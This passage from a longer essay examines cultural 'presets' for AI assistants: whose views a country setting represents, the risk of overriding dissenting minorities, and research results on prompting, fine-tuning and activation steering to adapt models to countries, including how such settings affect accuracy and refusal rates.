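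An operator could reduce the distance to zero by having the assistant say "wait" to a random 62% of users and "it's her decision" to the rest. But then about 53% of people (0.62² + 0.38²) would get an answer they agree with, instead of 62%. A father who asked twice might also get opposite advice. Matching a population's proportions makes sense for simulating a survey, but it is a poor way to advise people. If a preset is meant to represent the full range of views, each answer should describe that range.

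Few people side with the majority on everything. If A split 62 to 38 on each of ten unrelated questions, only 0.62¹⁰ of the population, or about 0.8%, would be in the majority on all ten. Real opinions cluster, so the true share would be higher. Still, a preset built from majority answers may describe someone few people in A resemble.

The majority also depends on where the operator draws the boundary. Suppose 60% of A's people live in the north, where 80% favour waiting, and 40% live in the south, where 35% do. The national figure is still 62% (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 35), but in the south the setting gives 65% of people the answer they reject.

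On many subjects, a country may have little shared culture for a preset to follow. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) analysed three large sets of survey data, the widest covering 67 countries, and found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Only conformity values, which in Schwartz's scheme include obedience and honouring one's parents, looked like good candidates for a shared national culture. The daughter's marriage may therefore be one of the subjects on which countries differ.

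### Models exaggerate what a country thinks

All of this assumes that the model knows what people in A believe, and an early test showed that it can be badly wrong. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked a model made by their employer, Anthropic, how people from particular countries would answer questions from international surveys. When asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model answered "morally unacceptable" 73.9% of the time and "acceptable" 0.5% of the time. Among actual Russians, about 31% called it unacceptable and 42.1% acceptable. The total variation distance was therefore at least 0.43, worse than in the 62/38 example, and the model got the most common answer wrong. It justified its choice by citing traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality.

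Another answer confused a people with its government. When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from Turkey would feel about the state banning calls for violent protest, the model correctly said that most Turks would accept a ban, as 57% did in the survey. But it based its answer partly on the Turkish government's restrictions on dissent, which are weak evidence of what Turks want.

That model is long out of date, but newer ones still make similar mistakes. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares advice from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini with the values that people in each country report in surveys. The advice was too individualist for Nigeria and India, but for Japan all three models treated people as more group-minded than their survey answers suggest, probably because the training text contains many old stereotypes about Japan.

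*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) explains why such errors are to be expected. Text rarely identifies its author's social group, so a passage that mentions "a blind person" may well be by a sighted writer, and models learn from such passages how a blind person supposedly talks. Training also rewards a model for predicting the most probable words, which favours a group's most common view over its rarer ones.

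They tested both ideas with 3,200 people and four models from 2023, covering 16 American identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each question, they compared 100 answers from members of a group with answers from outsiders imitating the group and from models told to speak as members. For several groups, the models sounded more like the outsiders. When the question was what life is like for the group, this happened in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 23 of 24 for White people. In an answer about immigration, GPT-4, speaking as a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. The effect did not appear in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

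The models' answers were also less varied than real people's on nearly every measure. Given five possible positions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three across 100 answers. Increasing the randomness of GPT-4's output didn't solve this, because the model began to write nonsense before its range of opinions matched people's. Although Wang and colleagues studied groups within one country, their explanation probably applies to national presets too, because people in country A have little reason to write "people in A believe", while foreign journalists and travel writers often do.

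Using the local language may not help much either. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that switching from English to Arabic made models' answers for different Arab countries more alike. The variation between countries shrank by 33.5% when the models described each country as observers, and by 15.7% when they answered as residents. A preset that mainly changes the language could therefore give Moroccans and Jordanians a generic Arab culture instead of their own.

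The obvious remedy is to train models on what people in each country actually say. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tried this with six small open models, using answers from 14 countries in the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of beliefs. They trained the models on 20 people per country and tested them on 80, keeping the two sets apart. In the test, a model learned a person's country, region, age, sex, class, education and marital status, and had to answer as that person would. Training brought the answers closer to the real ones, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100, but variety collapsed:

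| Measure | Before training | After training | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference between answers from different countries (0 to 100) | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 | 37.9 |
| Answer options used per question | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 1.7 | 3.6 |
| Answers that match the most common human choice | 39% to 42% | 46% to 58% | 50% |

When asked whether they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8% of real respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models chose "do not trust very much" every time.

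The first row of the table compares people across countries rather than within one, so it measures whether the settings stay distinct. After training, they barely did. An operator could train a model to respect 14 cultures and find that it gives Nigerians and New Zealanders the same answers. The researchers had the models always pick their most probable answer, which by itself reduces variety, but they also did this when testing the models before training, so it can't explain the drop.

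The evidence about minorities is more mixed. For the Nigerians whom the models matched worst, training on all 14 countries improved the fit in three of the six models. The fit got worse in all six only when the researchers left out the American and Australian data. Larger models might also lose less variety.

Even a model that finds the majority answer can overstate how many people share it. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied a method from anthropology to survey answers from people in ten countries and from ten models prompted to answer for those countries. The method uses the pattern of agreement among respondents to estimate their consensus answers and how strongly they agree. On corruption, the models reached the same consensus as people on at least 80% of questions but agreed with one another more strongly than people did. On science and technology, the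 models again agreed more than people did, but they matched less than half of people's consensus answers, so their consensus was largely one that people did not share. Ten models do not represent a population well, and some of the extra agreement may reflect how similar the models are. But an operator who checks a preset by asking several models would have the same problem.

In the study by Borah and colleagues, participants disagreed most about situations in their own country, which suggests that people also see a culture as more uniform from the outside. The models often picked the majority's choice but were poor at identifying which situations people disagreed about, with a correlation of 0.24 at best. The models also applied customs more strictly to locals than to foreigners. If a preset behaves the same way, it will give less leeway to someone in A who rejects a custom than to a tourist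 who has never heard of it.

### Minorities within minorities

Political philosophers have long discussed groups that win freedom from outsiders and then deny it to their own members. The standard example is the millet system of the Ottoman Empire, which let Greek Orthodox Christians, Armenians and Jews run their own religious affairs. The philosopher Moshe Halbertal notes in *Autonomy, Toleration, and Group Rights* that the communities tolerated by the empire's Muslim rulers did not allow individual dissent. Everyone had to belong to some community, and a member who lost faith in its teachings had no right of conscience against its leaders.

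Halbertal was responding to Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher who used the millets to show that tolerance between groups is different from freedom within them. Heyd (1996) summarizes the exchange in *Toleration*, the collection that contains both essays. Kymlicka argues that leaving a group alone can mean sacrificing its members' rights, including their freedom to abandon its religion. But he opposes forcing liberal ideas on groups that reject them, and looks for a compromise.

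Two presets that follow the majorities in A and B have a similar structure. Neither country imposes its customs on the other, but that doesn't help the 38% in A. The comparison exaggerates a preset's power, since an assistant can't punish anyone for ignoring its advice. But users of a preset may not know which community's rules they are hearing, whereas people in a millet did.

Halbertal replies that people can be free without being brought up to question their way of life, and that a state which insists on this kind of autonomy imposes its own idea of the good life. He doesn't think Orthodox Jewish schools are intolerant for teaching particular values, and he thinks the state should not interfere with them. By the same reasoning, an operator shouldn't write setting A to make parents doubt their customs. That seems right, but it gives the operator no reason to tell the 38% that the majority's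 custom is also theirs.

The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999) that protecting a group's customs often means protecting men's control over women. Many of the customs concern marriage and the home, and the people who speak for the group tend to be older men. An operator who asks community leaders to write the family section of a preset could easily end up protecting that control. A survey can also hide conflict within a group. If 80% of parents in A favoured waiting and only 44% of their adult children did, a survey of equal numbers of each would show 62% in favour, even though most of the adult children, who would have to do the waiting, were not.

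Chandran Kukathas, also a political theorist, defends leaving even illiberal groups alone. In "Are There Any Cultural Rights?" (1992), he argues that a group's authority rests on its members' willingness to stay, so the essential protection is their freedom to leave. Okin answered in 2002 that women with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. They may have had little schooling, married young and learned from childhood to put their families first. Many would rather stay with the families they love and be treated better.

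Ayelet Shachar, a legal scholar, tries to avoid this choice in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001). She would divide authority over a subject such as marriage, so that a religious body might decide who counts as married while the state governs the division of property. A member treated unfairly on one matter could turn to the other authority without leaving the group. A preset could work similarly if a user could keep it for language and manners but drop it for family advice.

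Kukathas's argument is weakest when the operator chooses the preset, because pupils and people who don't know about the preset can't readily leave. It would be absurd to emigrate to get different advice about a wedding. Moving to another company's assistant is much less drastic, and where people can do that easily, his argument has some force. But the user may lose whatever made the first assistant useful, such as its connection to schoolwork or public services.

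Departures also change the mix of users who remain. If half of the 38% stopped using the assistant, 81 of every 100 users would remain, and 62 of those 81, or 77%, would favour waiting. An operator who revised the preset based on users' ratings would conclude that A had become more traditional. The dissenters who stayed would find it even harder to get their view into the preset.

### Mixed households and migrants

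For some families, no single country is the right one. Suppose the father grew up in country A, the mother in country B, and they live in A. A setting based on location gives both parents A's answer, which favors the father. A setting that matches each user's outlook supports each parent's existing view and may prolong the argument. MOCCA, the online to-do list, could average a person's cultural background to choose a layout, but averaging "ask her to wait" and "let her decide" doesn't produce useful advice. Showing the full spread of views probably suits this family best, since each parent needs to understand why the other's view seems reasonable to so many people.

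A preset may also fit migrants poorly. If a family moved from A to B thirty years ago, a setting based on location will follow B and one based on language will follow A. The parents may keep customs that many people in A have since dropped, while their daughter has grown up with B's. Survey data also get old. Zhang, Xu and Zhang used World Values Survey answers from 2017 to 2021, so a preset built on them in 2026 would describe a country as it was several years earlier.

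### Whether a single default overrides fewer people

Defenders of presets can reply that a worldwide default also overrides people, and probably more of them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence for this from a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests, some leaning towards tradition or security and others towards secular values or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 models were almost all secular and self-expressive, and they fitted only 41% of people's preferences.

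To make the same comparison for A and B, suppose 10% of people in B think the daughter should wait and the two countries have equal populations. A single default of "she may choose" overrides 62% of people in A and 10% in B, or 36% overall. Presets that follow each country's majority override 38% in A and 10% in B, or 24% overall.

Presets override fewer people than the default does, but they override different people. The default overrides A's majority, who can hear their own view from neighbours and relatives, while the preset overrides people who may rarely hear theirs from anyone. If a daughter's whole family is telling her to wait, a model whose default leans towards B may give her the only advice that supports her side. A headcount can't settle whether that matters more than the larger number of people the default overrides, because it treats all unwelcome advice as equally harmful.

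An operator can avoid some of this conflict by having the assistant present several views. Models can do this but seldom do it unprompted. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when they sampled four separate answers from a model, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, on average. When they asked for four answers that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They wanted to collect better training data, but an operator could use the same request to draft answers for local people to correct. Ghosh and colleagues propose showing users several personas at once, though they note that researchers have rarely tested such designs on real users. Personas could also bring back the stereotypes that Wang and colleagues found, so it may be safer to present people's reasons without inventing characters.

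The best target also depends on the question. When a user asks what to give their boss, the majority's custom will usually do, because a user who dislikes it can easily say so and loses little. When the father asks about his daughter's marriage, the assistant can briefly describe the main views in A, ask which is closest to his own, and advise him from there without going below the floor. It shouldn't guess his view from his name or the country he lives in.

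## Building the preset and measuring what it changes

After choosing whose version of A's culture to follow, the operator has to get the model to follow it and then find out what else has changed. There are five common ways to build the setting:

| Method | What it involves for country A |
|---|---|
| User's country | The prompt states that the user is from A |
| Persona | The prompt tells the model to answer as if it were from A |
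| Prediction | The prompt asks how someone from A would answer |
| Fine-tuning | The maker continues the model's training on examples suited to A |
| Activation steering | The operator adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal calculations as it writes |

Anyone who can edit a system prompt can use the three kinds of prompt. Steering needs access to the model's internals, which outside operators have only if they can download the model. Fine-tuning needs the same access, unless the model's maker does the training for the operator.

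### Three prompts that sound alike

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond the same way to "I am from Egypt", "Answer as if you are from Egypt" and "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" A fourth prompt put the question in the local language without naming a country. They asked 101 questions from the World Values Survey of four models: Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They did this for 13 pairs of language and country: Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco; English for Britain, Kenya and the United States; Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico; French for Canada; Hindi for India; Russian for Russia; and Chinese for China. One answer for each combination of question, language and country pair, prompt and model makes 101 × 13 × 4 × 4 = 21,008 answers.

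Their main measure is directional alignment, which shows whether a prompt brought the model closer to what people in the country say. Let *B* be the model's answer to the plain English question, *R* its answer under the prompt, and *H* the spread of answers that people gave in the survey. Then

directional alignment = *d*(*B*, *H*) − *d*(*R*, *H*),

where *d* is a distance from 0 to 1. For answers without a natural order, *d* is the total variation distance. For ordered answers, it also takes account of how far apart they are, so moving from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts for less than moving to "strongly disagree". A positive result means that the prompt narrowed the gap. Wedgwood and colleagues also measured the shift, *d*(*R*, *B*), which is how far the answer moved in any direction.

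Under the prediction prompt, GPT-5.4's average gap fell from 0.343 to 0.270, so its directional alignment was 0.343 − 0.270 = 0.073. But its answers shifted by 0.261. A gap can't shrink by more than the answer moves, so the largest possible reduction was 0.261. The prompt achieved 28% of that, which means most of the movement did not bring the answers closer to the target.

A low ratio of alignment to shift is compatible with a good prediction, because each model gave a single answer while *H* is a spread of answers. In the survey where 62% of people in A say the daughter should wait, a model that first answers "her decision" is 0.62 away from them. If a prompt changes its answer to "wait", the distance falls to 0.38. The shift is 1, the largest possible, and the model now gives the majority's answer, but its directional alignment is only 0.24. It would help to know the smallest gap that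 any single answer could reach on each question.

The full results show the shift for each prompt, with directional alignment in brackets:

| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 (−0.005) | 0.166 (0.007) | 0.193 (0.031) | 0.261 (0.073) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 (−0.010) | 0.150 (0.018) | 0.192 (0.019) | 0.209 (0.019) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 (0.012) | 0.168 (0.038) | 0.216 (0.059) | 0.238 (0.075) |
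| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 (−0.034) | 0.169 (−0.007) | 0.216 (0.020) | 0.255 (0.034) |

Naming the user's country changed every model's answers, although nobody had requested a change and the instruction was to choose the option closest to "your view". Using the local language alone shifted answers by 0.105 to 0.137, which accounts for much of the change, but mentioning the country raised the average shift by a further 0.03 to 0.045. An operator who has no intention of building a preset, but puts the user's country in the system prompt so that the assistant can give weather forecasts, may therefore also be changing its answers about religion and family.

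Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which gained about the same from all three country prompts. Prediction probably worked better because it is a clearer task. The prompt "I am from Egypt" leaves it unclear whether the user wants an Egyptian answer, while asking what an Egyptian would say makes it clear that the model should describe Egyptians. This favours building a preset in two steps. The model first predicts what people in A think, then tells the father "Most people in A would ask her to wait". That way the assistant reports A's norms and doesn't have to pose as someone who holds them.

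The gains came mostly from well-known differences between countries. GPT-5.4's predictions improved by 0.187 on questions about religion and science, but they greatly overestimated the trust in institutions that Indians report and failed to predict the high trust that Chinese respondents report. Results were best for Jordan in three of the four models and weak for Britain, Canada and the United States in all four. Qwen's predictions for those three countries were further from the survey than its plain English answers. Naming a country seems to work best when its people's views differ sharply from the model's usual answers in ways that many people have written about. It is much less useful for telling similar countries apart.

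Wedgwood and colleagues also tried three models built for particular languages. None predicted its own region's answers as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini did. Jais-2-8B, an Arabic model, scored −0.022 on the Arab countries, where GPT-5.4 scored 0.114. The local models are small, so local training may still help. The comparison shows only that it didn't make up for whatever else these models lacked.

### Where country prompts fail

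Early evidence for country prompts was encouraging. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) placed five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses ten survey questions to locate countries on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival", a priority on security, to self-expression. Telling a model to answer as a person from a given country moved it closer to that country's position in 71% of cases for GPT-4o and 81% for GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan on the map fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

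With no country named, GPT-4o already answered much as Finns do, at a distance of 0.20 from Finland. Naming Finland in the prompt raised the distance to 2.43, perhaps because it moved the answers towards an exaggerated idea of the country. Results for Switzerland and Luxembourg were similar. By adding a preset, an operator in such a country could make the assistant answer less like the people there.

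Newer models have the same trouble. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, on a 24-question survey by Geert Hofstede, whose cultural dimensions MOCCA had used for its layouts. It ran the survey 50 times for each model and country, and added up the differences between the model's scores and the country's real scores on six dimensions. Across six countries, seven of the eight models came closer overall when a system prompt named the country. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance fell about 24%, from 1,037 to 792.

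The prompts for France, however, made the fit worse. The eight models' combined distance from France rose from 1,310 to 1,489, and every model told to answer as a French person ended up closer to the United States than to France. The prompts for Iran also made the fit slightly worse. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 varied their answers most from country to country, but neither was among the three most accurate models, and Luther and Brown conclude that both shifted their answers too far. Checking only that settings A and B gave different answers would not have caught this problem.

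Better wording helps to some extent. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to search for the prompts that best matched survey data, instead of relying on a person to write them. This improved the average fit of an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, but the fit was still poor for some countries. An operator serving one country should check that country's result, because the average could be good even if that country's preset is worse than no preset.

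### How steady the measurements are

All of these results come from survey questions, and several researchers doubt that a model's survey answers measure anything stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models of the time. In one experiment they reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text, neither of which changes what the question means. Yet the models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

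They also asked whether a model that fits a country on some values will fit it on others. They grouped countries by their scores on all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then again using only one or two. The two sets of groups agreed little better than chance, for both the human scores and the models' answers. A reviewer who finds setting A accurate about religion therefore can't assume it is accurate about work.

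The third experiment had models answer as people from 15 countries. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other, or 1.94 times with automatically improved prompts. Taken at face value, this implies that Nigerians would make a better stand-in for Japanese people than a model told to be Japanese, though part of the gap may come from comparing averages with individual choices. The human figures describe whole countries and are presumably averages, which lie closer together than single answers do.

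The form of a question can also make a model look biased. Earlier research found that GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues reproduced this when they forced the model to prefer one country, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it every time. Similarly, a test that lets the assistant answer only "make her wait" or "let her choose" could exaggerate the difference between settings A and B, because in a real conversation the assistant can also suggest that the father talk to his daughter.

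Khan and colleagues allow that the assumptions behind such tests may hold in particular circumstances, and recommend that researchers publish their method before they see the results. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the test by Tao and colleagues with twelve models and varied the wording. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten all landed in the self-expression half, and GPT-4o came out close to where the earlier study had put the GPT models. The finding of a general Western lean is therefore fairly secure despite the criticism.

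A model's exact position on the map can change with the tone of the system prompt. Switching from a neutral tone to a friendly or combative one moved one model by 2.4 units. Jordan's improvement of 3.74 units in the earlier study exceeds that shift, so it is unlikely to be an accident of wording. Finland's deterioration of 2.23 units is less certain because it is slightly smaller than the shift. The 2.4 units was the largest shift among the models, but GPT-4o was one of the noisier ones.

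Nguyen and Ahmad propose a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

(σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

The numerator adds the variation from repeating a question to the variation from rewording it. The denominator is the variation between different models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), so in those cases the noise was larger than the differences the survey was meant to detect. However, the ratio can also be high because the models agree with one another, even if each model's answers are fairly steady.

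Testers measure a preset's effect by comparing the assistant's answers across settings. Suppose the assistant rates the importance of parental consent at 7 out of 10 under setting A and 5 under setting B. This two-point difference is probably real if rewording the question typically moves the rating by 0.5, but if rewording moves it by 3, asking one question per setting would provide almost no evidence of the preset's effect. Testers should therefore ask each question in several wordings, under every setting and with no preset, before attributing a difference to the preset.

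A preset should also combine answers the way people do, because it could match A's average on every question and still combine the answers in a way that no family in A would recognize. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared models' answers with those of people in six countries. A Mistral model came very close to the American averages when it reasoned first and gave varied answers, but its answers to different questions went together in ways that people's don't. People who want religion to have a bigger role in society, for instance, may also be more likely to want mothers of young children at home. On Libovický's measure of such patterns, the model was 1.62 away from Americans, while the human populations were 0.64 to 0.95 from each other.

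### Training a model to adapt only on cue

The effects of fine-tuning can easily spread too far. A model trained to prefer Korean drinks may recommend them to everyone. *CoCoA* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train models to adapt only when the text signals a culture.

Each training example uses the same two items in two contexts. After "A representative Korean dessert drink", the model should give *sikhye* a higher probability than espresso. After "Alone at home, drinking", it should favour neither. The model can't meet both aims by making *sikhye* more likely everywhere, so it has to learn to respond to the context.

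The training works with a score for each item *e* in context *c*:

*s*(*e*|*c*) = log *P*(*e*|*c*) − α log *P*₀(*e*).

*P*(*e*|*c*) is the probability that the model gives the item in that context, and *P*₀(*e*) is the probability that the original model gave it with no context at all. Subtracting the second term corrects for some words being more common than others, and α sets how strong the correction is. Let *g* be the score of the Korean item minus the score of the Western one. Training then reduces three penalties:

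- With a Korean cue, the penalty is −log σ(*g*/τ), where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty shrinks as the Korean item moves ahead.
- Without a cue, the penalty is (*g*/κ)², which is zero only when the two items score the same.
- A further penalty, also without a cue, grows as *g* moves away from its value in the original model. This limits side effects from the training on Korean cues.

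The constants τ and κ set how sharply the penalties respond. Lee and colleagues kept the original model's parameters fixed and trained only a small set of added ones.

They measured the result by how often the Western item scored higher than the local one. The ideal is 0% with a cue and 50% without. Across four open models and ten language settings, the figure with a cue fell from 43% to 24%, and without one it averaged 50.2%. They also adapted BiasEdit, an existing method for removing social stereotypes, to the same task. In Korean, with a Llama model, BiasEdit cut the figure with a cue from 47% to 21%, but it also cut the figure without a cue from 49% to 22%, so the model now favoured Korean items with or without a cue. CoCoA's figures for the same model and language were 4% with a cue and 51% without.

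The average is 50.2%, but some individual results were further from 50%. Without a cue, the Llama model still preferred Vietnamese items, with the Western one ahead only 36% of the time, while the Mistral model leaned towards Western items in Korean, at 59%. A score of 50% means that the context doesn't favor either culture's items. The model may still write espresso more often than *sikhye*, because the score corrects for how common each word is. Treating a Korean and a Western drink as equals is also a choice of baseline, and a designer who included Indian and Mexican drinks would have a different one.

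Lee and colleagues tested only fill-in-the-blank tasks with explicit cues, which are very different from advice about marriage. But a maker could use the same idea for a preset by pairing questions where A's customs matter with questions where they don't. For example, the maker could pair "What should I give my boss in A?" with "What should I give my boss?", so that the model learns not to assume A when answering the second question.

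*CALM*, by Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), infers a culture from subtler cues, including idioms, role titles, tone and formality. The system then estimates which culture its own draft reflects and revises the draft if the two cultures don't match. The researchers report better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks. It would be risky as a preset, because a formal tone is weak evidence of what a father thinks about marriage, and a setting nobody selected would shape his answer.

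### Adding a direction to the activations

Steering relies on the fact that a model may know facts about a culture without using them. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange", but when the question specified Japan, it answered "green", which is right for most Japanese pumpkins. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) tried to get models to use such knowledge without mentioning the country.

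As a model reads text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations. These represent what the model has worked out so far. Veselovsky and colleagues computed a direction for a country in four steps, here with Turkey as the example:

1. They collected questions with a local and an American answer, such as which of two names is more likely to be the user's.
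2. They ran the model on each question twice, once with "I live in Turkey" in front and once without.
3. At a chosen layer *j*, they recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, *h*⁽ʲ⁾.
4. They averaged the activations for each version and subtracted one average from the other:

*v*⁽ʲ⁾ = mean of *h*⁽ʲ⁾ with the country − mean of *h*⁽ʲ⁾ without it.

What the questions have in common cancels out, leaving roughly the difference that "I live in Turkey" makes. To steer the model, they gave it a new prompt that didn't mention Turkey and added the direction at the same layer as it wrote each token:

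new *h*⁽ʲ⁾ = *h*⁽ʲ⁾ + α*v*⁽ʲ⁾.

Here α sets the strength. If each activation had only two numbers and averaged (3, 1) with the country and (1, 2) without it, the direction would be (2, −1). With α = 0.5, an activation of (0, 4) would become (1, 3.5). A negative α shifts activations the opposite way, which made answers more American in the experiments.

To find a good layer, the researchers copied activations from a prompt with cultural context into a run without it, one layer at a time. Local answers became much more likely when they copied layers between about 23 and 30. Copying earlier layers did little because the rest of the run overwrote the information, and copying later ones reproduced the first prompt's answer. Steering worked in a similar range, about layers 19 to 28.

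Steering worked less well than naming the country in the prompt. For Turkey, the model gave the local answer 56% of the time when the prompt's language was the only clue to the culture, 70% with steering and 91% when the prompt named Turkey. Steering closed about 40% of the gap. But steered stories and recipes varied more than those from prompts that named the country. A GPT-4o judge also rated them less stereotyped in four of five languages, though people from those cultures might have disagreed.

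Adding a country's direction sometimes produces another country's culture. With the Turkish direction added, the model answered a request for a traditional dance with the *dabke*, which it described as coming from Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. The direction for Bangladesh produced a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in India, and the Russian one produced a recipe for Ukrainian borscht. These are single examples, but a preset that presented one country's national dish as another's would cause offence if the two countries were in a border dispute.

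One explanation is that the directions partly steer the model away from American answers. When Veselovsky and colleagues averaged the directions for the other countries and applied the result to Turkish prompts, the model gave local answers 68% of the time, almost as often as with Turkey's own direction. They saw a similar improvement when the wrong answers came from several cultures, so the direction does more than steer away from America. Still, an operator in A should test with wrong answers from neighbouring countries too, because choosing between A and the United States is too easy.

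### Changing one value without changing others

Suppose an operator wants setting A to give more weight to parents' wishes and change nothing else. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, found that such narrow changes are difficult to make. They steered three small open models along the two scales of the Inglehart–Welzel map, with Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam as targets.

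Dang and colleagues wrote dilemmas with two options because direct survey questions often produced refusals or neutral answers. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the plan. They recorded the probability the model gave to each option. They computed the steering directions much as Veselovsky and colleagues did, but used the difference between the two options in each dilemma and didn't name any country.

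Ideally, steering a model towards traditional values would leave its position on the survival scale alone. To measure how far it did, they used an entanglement ratio:

*E* = (movement on the other scale) / (movement on the intended scale).

With perfect control, the ratio would be 0. The three models averaged 0.72, 0.77 and 0.81, so each unit of intended movement came with about three-quarters of a unit of unintended movement. Combining steering with a detailed prompt about the country reduced the ratio from 0.72 to 0.53 for one model, but it stayed above 0.7 for the other two.

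This may be less of a defect than it seems, because the two scales are also correlated among people, at 0.474 across countries in the World Values Survey. Dang and colleagues suggest that the models have picked up a real dependency. If the aim is to imitate a whole country, changing both scales together may even be right.

This is a problem for a preset meant to change one thing. The traditional end of the scale combines obedience in children with the importance of God, national pride, respect for authority and opposition to abortion. The survival end includes distrust of other people, reluctance to sign petitions and disapproval of homosexuality. An operator who steered towards tradition to support parents could get an assistant that also discourages a student from signing a petition. A correlation across countries doesn't justify this, because it is weak evidence about individuals. For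 example, a father in A who wants a say in his daughter's wedding may have signed many petitions.

The operator can do better by being specific. An instruction about how to discuss parental consent is narrower than a direction for traditional values, although the prompts that Dang and colleagues tested also moved both scales. After any such change, the tester should ask the model about nearby subjects, such as abortion, national pride and obedience at work, to see whether those answers have changed too. Any changes are part of what the preset does, even if its description doesn't mention them.

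### Testing what should change and what should not

A review of a preset needs some questions whose answers should differ between settings and others whose answers should stay the same, including questions about facts and safety and ordinary requests for help. It needs both kinds because a preset that changed every answer would pass a test made only of the first, and a preset that did nothing would pass a test made only of the second.

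Wedgwood and colleagues give a simple example for the second group. A woman of 20 in the United States is old enough to drive, whether the model is talking to her, playing her or describing her. For countries A and B, the test might include:

| Question | What should happen under A and B |
|---|---|
| What day is 03/04/2027? | Changes: 3 April under A, 4 March under B |
| What should I give my boss? | Changes: follows each country's office customs |
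| My child has swallowed a battery. What should I do? | Same advice and urgency; only the emergency number differs |
| Which country does the border region belong to? | Same account of who claims it and who controls it |
| Why does my spreadsheet formula return an error? | Same diagnosis, with equally careful help |
| Does the law in A let my adult daughter marry without my consent? | Same answer, since the question names the country |

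The question of whether to stop the daughter belongs in both groups, because the account of local custom should change between settings while the limits set by the floor should stay the same. Neither setting may suggest threatening her.

There is some evidence that cultural settings affect the second group. Dang and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual test of knowledge and reasoning, and averaged the scores over the four countries:

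| Setting | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 73.4% | 60.8% |
| Short persona prompt | 58.7% | 71.8% | 59.3% |
| Detailed country profile | 59.8% | 71.9% | 56.2% |
| Steering | 56.1% | 70.7% | 56.4% |
| Country profile and steering | 56.7% | 70.4% | 53.0% |

Gemma lost almost eight points with the strongest setting, while Llama did slightly better with a country profile than with none. Chance could explain differences of one or two points, but not a drop of eight. The models are small, and larger ones may be less affected, but the test shows that a setting about values can make a model answer fewer questions correctly.

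Fine-tuning has had mixed effects. CoCoA barely changed a Llama model's scores on five general benchmarks, where the largest drop was 0.38 points. But Libovický cites 2025 research by Adilazuarda and colleagues, who found that training on World Values Survey data can undermine a model's factual knowledge. The results may differ because CoCoA also trains the model on contexts where culture should make no difference.

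A setting can also affect whether users get an answer. In the tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, Gemini gave a usable answer to 85% of questions in the local language, but to only 80% when the prompt named the user's country and 79% when it asked for a prediction. Its refusals were concentrated in Arabic. When Dang and colleagues put survey questions directly to Llama, its refusal rate rose from 10% with a short persona prompt to 30% with a detailed country profile. Context can also reduce refusals. When the prompt gave no cultural context, GPT-4o refused 64% of the questions by Veselovsky and colleagues about where a user was likely to live. A reviewer should also check that users in A don't get more refusals on questions about medicines or emergencies, which these tests didn't cover.

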